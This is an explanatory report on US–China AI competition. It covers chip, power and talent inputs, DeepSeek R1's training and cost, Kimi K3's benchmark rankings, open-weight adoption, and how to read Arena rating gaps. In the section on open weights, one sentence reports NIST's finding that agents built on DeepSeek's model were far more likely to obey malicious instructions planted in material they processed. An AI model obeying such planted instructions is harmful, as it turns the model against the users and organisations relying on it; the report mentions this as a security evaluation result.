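# Does China's rapid technological progress change the course of AI competition between the superpowers?

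## What would count as a change in the course of AI competition

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the most capable systems and win users for them, and their governments compete over the chips, electricity and skilled people they need. American companies have so far built the strongest models. Chinese companies follow some months behind, usually charge less, and let anyone download many of their models. China has also advanced quickly in related fields such as chipmaking, power generation and robotics. Politicians and analysts often conclude that this progress is changing the course of the competition, but they mean different things by that. A claim about who is ahead needs different evidence from a claim about what governments will do.

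### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's software gradually adjusts in response to the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers build one. They first gather an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which requires less computing and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of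 dollars. Each question then costs money to answer, and the cost is higher now that many models work through a problem at length before they answer.

Compute is the computing power available to train and run models. It comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series or Google's TPU. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of those used at the frontier, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. A supply this concentrated is easy to restrict. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls (legal limits on sales abroad) on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it tightened the controls a year later. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a congressional committee that these controls and a shortage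 of capital still constrain Chinese developers.

The chips need a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Skilled people cost less than computing. Epoch AI used company filings and press reports to estimate how three developers spend their money. Compute made up about 70% of the American company Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. It made up around 60% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, but each spent only a little over $300 million in total during the months its filings cover (nine for MiniMax, six for Z.ai). The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from leaked projections.

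The two countries are strong in different inputs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Investment is also lopsided. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion for data centres in the United States, according to *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The two sums cover slightly different things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

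China looks stronger on energy and people. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*), and it trains far more of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a top AI conference. Many go on to work in America, though the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

A country's AI is only as strong as its weakest input, as ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts it, because a surplus of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another. Data centres stand idle without power and produce nothing without data or researchers. The importance of a Chinese advance therefore depends on which input is in shortest supply. Cheap electricity may change very little while chips are the limit, but a great deal once China has enough of them.

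### The main developers in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on its index of model ability in November 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also train large models, and Amazon and Nvidia have their own.

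Epoch AI counts these companies' chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Its middle estimates for the end of 2025 range from 1.7 million for OpenAI to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. The error margins are wide enough that Google may have had the most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies.

China has more developers, and they come from odder places. For a study of job advertisements, Epoch AI picked six of the most notable:

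- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which runs the chatbot Doubao
- DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund
- Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi
- Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models
- MiniMax, which makes chat, video and companion apps

Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and even the food-delivery company Meituan also train models. Gul considers the number of companies a strength, because China would stay in the contest even if one or two failed badly. But they have to share a small national stock of chips.

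Most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and adapt. The three American leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access. The American companies earn far more revenue this way, while open weights help the Chinese developers reach users they could not otherwise reach.

### Four questions about the competition

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Ostrovsky that people disagree about whether the race is towards human-level general intelligence, robots, or the use of AI across the economy. Chan argues that China is running "several different AI races" and putting more weight on efficiency, adoption and machines in the physical world than on general intelligence. The disagreement becomes manageable if one asks separately who leads and by how much, how fast the leaders move, what rules governments set, and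 whose AI the world uses.

The usual measure of who leads is lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model of equal measured ability. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that an American model has already reached. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A lag that settled below four months would count as a change, as would a Chinese model reaching a new level first, but one good month for a Chinese company would not.

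Lag is an incomplete measure. It covers only models that outsiders can test, and high scores do not guarantee useful work. When Epoch AI gave the two models at the top of its index real tasks from its own office, neither met the standard it sets for employees. The gap in scores can also widen while the lag stays constant. If the leaders gain ten points a year on a test, a rival six months behind trails by five points. If the leaders then double their speed and the rival stays six months behind, it trails by ten points.

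A close Chinese rival could either speed up the leading American companies or slow them down. Fear of being overtaken could lead them to spend more, release sooner and test less. But a cheap rival could also take the customers whose payments finance the next generation of chips. Either effect should be measured against the trend before the Chinese advance. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so an advance would have to change that trend, or a company's own budget or release schedule, to count.

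**What rules governments set.** A rule that a government adopts, drops or delays is better evidence of change than speeches about a race, because here too people can use one event to support opposite arguments. If Chinese models improve, an American official can call for tighter export controls to protect the lead, or for looser ones to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The Trump administration took something like the second view in December 2025, when it agreed to let vetted Chinese buyers have Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful accelerator, while holding back the newest chips. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) describes this as a bet on keeping China reliant on older American technology, and notes the critics' reply that the H200 is good enough to erode the American advantage.

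**Whose AI the world uses** depends heavily on what one counts. DW reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had about 700 million downloads by January 2026, more than any other open-weight family. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. Yet the six Chinese developers in an Epoch AI study, summarised in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, together have about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. People can download a model for free and never use it, while revenue undercounts the use of free models that other companies run themselves, so neither measure is enough on its own.

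Events in the summer of 2026 show how much the answers can differ. At one point in mid-July, Chinese models held the top five places and six of the top ten by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Fortune (2026) attributed this to the models' competitive ability and much lower prices. Well-known American companies had also adopted Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive had said that its customer service ran on Qwen, and Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. In the same month, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads because of Chinese advances.

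None of this required a Chinese company to take the lead, and in November the two best models on Epoch AI's index were still American. Chinese companies were some months behind, but they had given buyers a cheaper choice and created a problem for Washington. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so its rankings exaggerate how much of the wider market had moved. Interviewed for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan Ho-him and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". Someone could accept that judgement about the lead and still think that China's effect so far has been on prices and policy.

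### Why cause is hard to establish

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese AI famous. Donald Trump took office the same day, as Ostrovsky notes. Later that year, his administration published an AI plan that called for removing regulatory barriers and exporting American technology to allies. DeepSeek may have shaped that plan, but a new president with a general dislike of regulation might have produced much the same plan without R1. Because the two events coincided, we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

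Spending raises the same difficulty, though the records are better. Chan gives Microsoft's investment in AI for 2025 as about $80 billion. Microsoft announced that figure on January 3, 2025, 17 days before R1, so it was not a response to that model. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, tripled during 2025, but it had also tripled during 2024, from about 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Because this growth was under way before R1, its continuation afterward is not by itself evidence of DeepSeek's influence.

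A steady trend does not prove that China had no influence, however. Such rapid growth is hard to sustain, and investors might have pulled back in 2025 without a foreign rival to justify the spending. A baseline drawn from earlier plans is itself a guess about what would have happened. American companies also compete with each other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The two companies want the same customers, so they would have reason to spend heavily even if China had no AI industry.

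People's stated reasons are limited evidence of China's influence, because companies that want lighter regulation and officials who want larger budgets both benefit from mentioning China. Such statements are stronger evidence when they come with a changed budget or a withdrawn rule, and stronger still when the speaker had previously opposed the change.

Influence also runs from America to China. Chan argues that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry, which may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Some Chinese progress draws directly on American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heim expects the gap would be larger without it. Chan accepts that distillation helps but thinks it can't explain everything, since Chinese laboratories also publish original methods that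 American researchers recognise as real advances. To the extent that Heim is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and a short lag is weaker evidence of China's independent strength than it seems. Distillation alone can't put China ahead, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

A practical way to judge whether an event changed the competition is to compare what companies and governments had planned before it with what they did afterwards, and to look for anything else that happened at the same time. This works well for a model release, which has a date, but less well for something like electricity, where China's advantage has built up over many years. In that case, the useful test is whether the input limits what American or Chinese developers can do.

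### The eight cases

The cases cover four factors that could let China alter the competition: its technical capacity, its resources, the continuity of its government, and its strength in technologies other than AI. They include weak points, especially the shortage of chips, because listing only successes would overstate China's influence. Most have dated events or published plans, so conditions before and after can be compared. The evidence runs from 2017, when Beijing issued its national AI plan, to December 2026.

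| Case | Factor it tests | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Technical capacity | Whether a cheap, downloadable model changes American spending and worldwide use |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Technical capacity | How far Chinese models trail, and whether the lag is shrinking |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Technical capacity and resources | Whether China can make enough compute to contest the lead |
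| Export controls on chips and rare earths, 2022 to 2026 | Resources | What each government can deny the other, and how that changes the rules |
| China's electricity supply | Resources | Whether power limits the pace of either country |
| State plans and changes of government | Continuity of government | Whether steady aims over many years bring an advantage in AI |
| Robots, biotechnology and quantum computing | Technologies other than AI | Whether a lead in AI decides the wider contest between the two powers |
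| The Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 | Technical capacity and continuity of government | Whether a close rival makes an agreed slowdown more or less likely, and whether one would last |

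## DeepSeek R1, January 2025, and the spread of downloadable Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. On most tests it scored close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in September 2024. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and use it commercially. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors began to doubt that good AI needed so many expensive chips.

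DeepSeek had more money behind it than the early coverage suggested. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used AI in its trading, bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model in it.

### The base model and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights sit in small networks called experts, and only a few of these are used for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, in most layers one shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight more from a pool of 256. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one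 token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size.

This design works badly if the router keeps picking the same few experts, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler fix. The router adds a small number to each expert's score when it chooses, and after every training step the software lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek's researchers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed the model's working memory of a conversation. Patel and colleagues estimate that the compression shrinks this memory by about 93%.

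DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export limits. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Newspapers widely reported this figure as "$6 million", often as the cost of R1.

The figure is credible for what it covers. Epoch AI checked it with a common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. For the training to take as long as DeepSeek reported, the chips must have run at only about 23% of their top speed, which is if anything slower than one might expect. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas instead and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours.

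But the figure of about $6 million covers only the official training of one model. DeepSeek's researchers state that it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, and that running them cost another $944 million. These are outsiders' estimates, and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. Still, a competitor with $6 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did. The fair comparison is with the cost of training one American model, which was tens of millions of dollars for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

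Even that gap may be ordinary progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat weaker than American models already several months old. By this reckoning, V3 could cost about eight times less to train and still fit the trend. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes him calling it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but Epoch AI, which did not, guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

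### Training on questions with checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company turned V3 into a reasoning model. The researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code against tests.

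For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the software scores each one against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average reward is 0.25, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all 16 answers earn the same reward. The usual earlier method trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary, which saves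 a lot of memory and computing.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had taught it to check its own work. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek made R1 by starting again from V3's base version. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, applied more reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language, trained it on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The reasoning work, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000 at the same $2 an hour.

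R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science questions. It was much weaker on short factual questions, scoring 30.1% against 47%. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six of them.

DeepSeek caught up in four months partly because the reasoning stage cost so little. Reasoning was a new field, and a developer with a strong base model could make large gains with modest computing. Patel and colleagues expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leaders had put more computing into reasoning. They also point out that hardly anyone noticed when Google released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, although it scored better than R1 on the three tests Google reported.

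It is less clear how far DeepSeek relied on American models. Its researchers write that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they did not add such text on purpose. Patel and colleagues also think some of the data came from OpenAI's models. This text might have improved the base model, but it doesn't explain the gains from reinforcement learning, which came from checking R1-Zero's own answers.

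### The market fall and American spending

Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% on Monday, January 27. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports the loss in market value as $589 billion, while StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* puts it at $593 billion, more than double the previous one-day record for any company. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reports that by mid-afternoon the chip designer Broadcom was down more than 19% and the power company Vistra more than 25%. Power companies had risen in 2024 on the expectation that AI would need enormous amounts of electricity, so their fall suggests that investors had begun to doubt it.

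In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University explained the investors' reasoning that it may not be worth spending ten times as much to be first if a fast follower can capture much of the gain. He added that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

The heads of the American companies drew the opposite conclusion. Microsoft's Satya Nadella pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive but wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before", as TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* reported.

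Spending since then has followed the executives' view. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and more than $400 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure already looks far too low next to Rhodium Group's forecast of about twice as much, even though that forecast covers more companies. The estimate for China's main cloud providers in 2025 was under $40 billion, though Bank of America put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion.

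So R1 did not make American companies cut back. It is harder to show that R1 made them spend more. Microsoft's plan for 2025 came before R1. The $500 billion Stargate project, a private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, was announced in the week before the market fell. R1 was then only a few days old, so the several companies involved could hardly have planned the project in response. Growth in AI chip sales also did not obviously change after R1's release.

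The evidence that DeepSeek affected the timing of releases is better. Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained its model. But OpenAI had already published results for o3, a model well ahead of both o1 and R1, so its releases probably moved by only weeks.

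### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, before the United States had put anything into orbit. The comparison implies that a shock from abroad will prompt the American government to act, as Sputnik did. Within a year of the launch, the government had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for science and language teaching. By 1966 NASA accounted for more than 4% of federal spending, although the decision to go to the Moon followed a later shock, Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961.

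In January 2025 some people expected a similar response. Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, told clients that DeepSeek would probably lead to more federal money for AI research and infrastructure, Meyer reported. President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries", but also said cheaper methods were good because companies could spend less. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 proved the president right to have rescinded Joe Biden's rules on AI safety. Trump had already rescinded them, so R1 can't have caused the decision.

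Washington created nothing in 2025 on the scale of NASA or the education act. In May the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, by more than half, but Congress later refused most of the cut. The administration's AI plan that summer made a small but direct response to China by telling a centre in the Commerce Department to test Chinese models. The centre published its first results on DeepSeek in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced then that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, whereas American officials in 1958 did not talk about Soviet rockets that way.

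Another objection to the Sputnik comparison is that the Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek matched a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. "Sputnik moment" is a fair description of the surprise in the markets but a poor one of what the government did next, because the huge building programme of 2025 was mostly private and had begun before R1.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

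R1 also surprised people who assumed that China's best AI researchers train in America. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek recruits only in China and holds events at Peking University and Zhejiang University, where many of its staff studied. It had about 150 employees in January 2025 and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. It also seems to have kept most of its staff. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists nearly 200 authors and marks only five as having left the team, though it doesn't show who left later or where they went.

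DeepSeek is only one company, but the share of NeurIPS researchers who work in China has also grown. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that China also publishes more AI research than any other country. If a team recruited entirely in China can come within months of the frontier, stricter American visa rules would do little to slow China and might keep useful people out of American laboratories. The NeurIPS figures end in 2022, so we can't use them to judge whether DeepSeek's success has persuaded more researchers to stay in China or return.

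### The spread of open weights

Chinese companies had begun to favour open weights well before R1. Luong counts 32 open Chinese models in Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 337 for 2025, and finds that open models already outnumbered closed ones in China in 2023. The number of open US models rose from 213 to 622 between 2022 and 2025, but the United States has always had more closed models than open ones. Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. R1 made the approach famous, and start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have moved from a mix of open and closed models towards open ones.

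Export controls may have encouraged this. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" software for language models, meaning they made their own copy to work on. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. The increase was largest around chip controls. The timing suggests that developers who fear losing access to foreign technology turn to tools they can run themselves, but other things were changing in those weeks, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

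By most counts, use of downloadable Chinese models has grown quickly since R1. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also shows this growth. It takes its download share from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in downloads of DeepSeek's models | Nearly 1,000% | January to September 2025 | NIST |
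| Chinese models among the ten most downloaded on Hugging Face | 7 | November to December 2025 | Luong |
| Models that other developers derived from Qwen | More than 100,000 | End of 2025 | Luong |
| Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads | 41%, the largest of any country | Year to July 2026 | Xinhua |

Price is one obvious reason Chinese models spread. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thinks most of the difference was OpenAI's profit margin and that DeepSeek was selling at close to cost. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored the same on one widely used index.

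However, a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it needs many more tokens to finish the job. When NIST compared costs at a similar level of performance, one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. NIST also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. NIST belongs to the department whose secretary was celebrating American dominance, so its choice of comparisons calls for some caution, but the security results would worry a bank or a hospital.

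Governments as well as developers have adopted the models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis of its latest regional model, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI system would run on DeepSeek. In the United States, according to Luong, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz guessed that 80% of start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure seems much too high for start-ups in general but more plausible for those that already use open models.

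### Does openness help China advance?

Luong argues that open weights create a feedback loop. Chinese laboratories improve on each other's models without paying for pre-training again, smaller firms adapt them to particular jobs, and new companies attract customers and staff by releasing popular models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller versions of Qwen, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool.

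The loop seems to work best for small models. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions fine-tuned by other developers repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, but the advantage was smaller for larger models. This helps a factory that needs a cheap model for one task more than it helps a company trying to overtake OpenAI, which needs computing power for its own large training runs. A developer also learns little from people who run its model on their own machines, since it doesn't see their questions or the model's answers.

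The benefit also spreads outside China. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy almost immediately any improvement that DeepSeek published. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the US Department of Energy has started a programme for open models in science. Chinese competition is a likely cause of these changes in American behaviour, although Meta had been releasing open weights for years.

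Downloads are a weak measure of how widely Chinese models have spread. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small captioning tool from ByteDance, and its popularity doesn't show who supplies the assistants that people use every day. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers use Chinese open models about as readily as Chinese researchers do, but that American patents rarely mention these models, though they often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They suspect that company lawyers prefer not to name a Chinese model, so patents probably understate its use. Neither downloads nor patent mentions measure how much paid work the models do.

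Free models also earn little, as the revenue gap between the six Chinese developers and the two American leaders suggests. DeepSeek can afford this because High-Flyer funds it. Others need investors, and a popular free model helps attract them. MiniMax, for example, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. The amount raised was still less than Anthropic spent in an average month of 2025.

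## Kimi K3, July 2026, and how far Chinese models trail American ones

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself said that K3 was weaker overall than those two, so there was little argument about who led. Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, mostly because they are based on different tests.

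### A bigger and more expensive model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Like V3, it is a mixture of experts. For each token, the router picks 16 of the 896 experts, so K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. That is under 4% of the total, compared with 5.5% in V3.

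To spread work evenly across V3's experts, DeepSeek's engineers had to choose how far the software adjusted the experts' scores after each training step. Moonshot's software removes that choice by calculating how to divide the work directly from the spread of the router's scores. Moonshot also changed how layers combine their results. In an ordinary model each layer adds its result to a running total, whereas K3's later layers can selectively use the results of particular earlier ones. The company estimates that K3's design, data and training methods together make about 2.5 times better use of computing power than those of its predecessor, K2. If so, the gain matters a good deal to a company that can't easily buy more chips.

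*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27. Few people can run the model, because the weights alone fill about 1.4 terabytes, even at about half a byte each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators.

K3 was also less of a bargain than R1 had been. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its earlier model K2.6. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost $0.94 per task, only about 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, though about a third as much as Fable 5. It was also slow, averaging 56 minutes per task on a test of long office projects, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

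### From third place to ninth

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives the July scores on the company's nine-test index as 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for K3 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. The next best Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. Fable 5 had taken first place on June 9 with a four-point lead, so no public American model had scored above 56 before then. K3 therefore reached 57 about five weeks after an American model first passed that level. This lag is very short, but it slightly understates how far K3 trailed, because K3 was still three points behind Fable 5.

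Other rankings that month put K3 anywhere from first to tenth. RANE (2026) reported it first on the coding list of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to a question. MUFG (2026) showed it tenth on a general list, just above GPT-5.6 Sol and below several older Claude models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published, and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

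Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on the day of K3's release that benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model did real work. Moonshot listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" among K3's limitations. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but that its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model makes up an answer, had risen from 39% to 51%.

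By September 15 K3 had dropped to ninth. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) attributes the fall to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, but changes to the index may also explain some of it. On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test on which the best models no longer differed much, added harder office tasks, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives the model 44 on the revised index. The drop from 57 doesn't mean that K3 got worse, because the two scores come from different versions of the index.

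Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) ranks it fourth of 215 models rather than second, perhaps because the full list has entries that Willison does not mention. Fable 5.1 led the index on September 4, so judging by the October scores, no public American model had passed 53 by then. K3.1 Pro therefore reached 55 at most seven weeks after the first American model did.

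K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, so Moonshot gained about 11 points without pre-training a new model. The American companies soon moved ahead again. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on November 17, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. At the start of December, K3.1 Pro was fifth at best, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (first), Neon (third), Astra and Opus 5.5.

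Twice in four months, a Chinese model came within three points of the lead, then fell further behind within weeks. The ranking on any given day depends heavily on who has just released a model.

### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from their Arena ratings, reported as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating. ABC News cites the index among reports suggesting that China is erasing the American lead.

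That division has no useful meaning. Ratings of this kind predict how often voters will prefer one model's answer to another's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

By the rating formula, a 39-point difference means the American model should win about 56% of comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%, but every prediction would stay the same.

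Winning 56% of votes is a small lead. But people on Arena vote on answers to whatever they ask, and many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. The result is much better evidence of which chatbot people like than of which model could finish a week's work.

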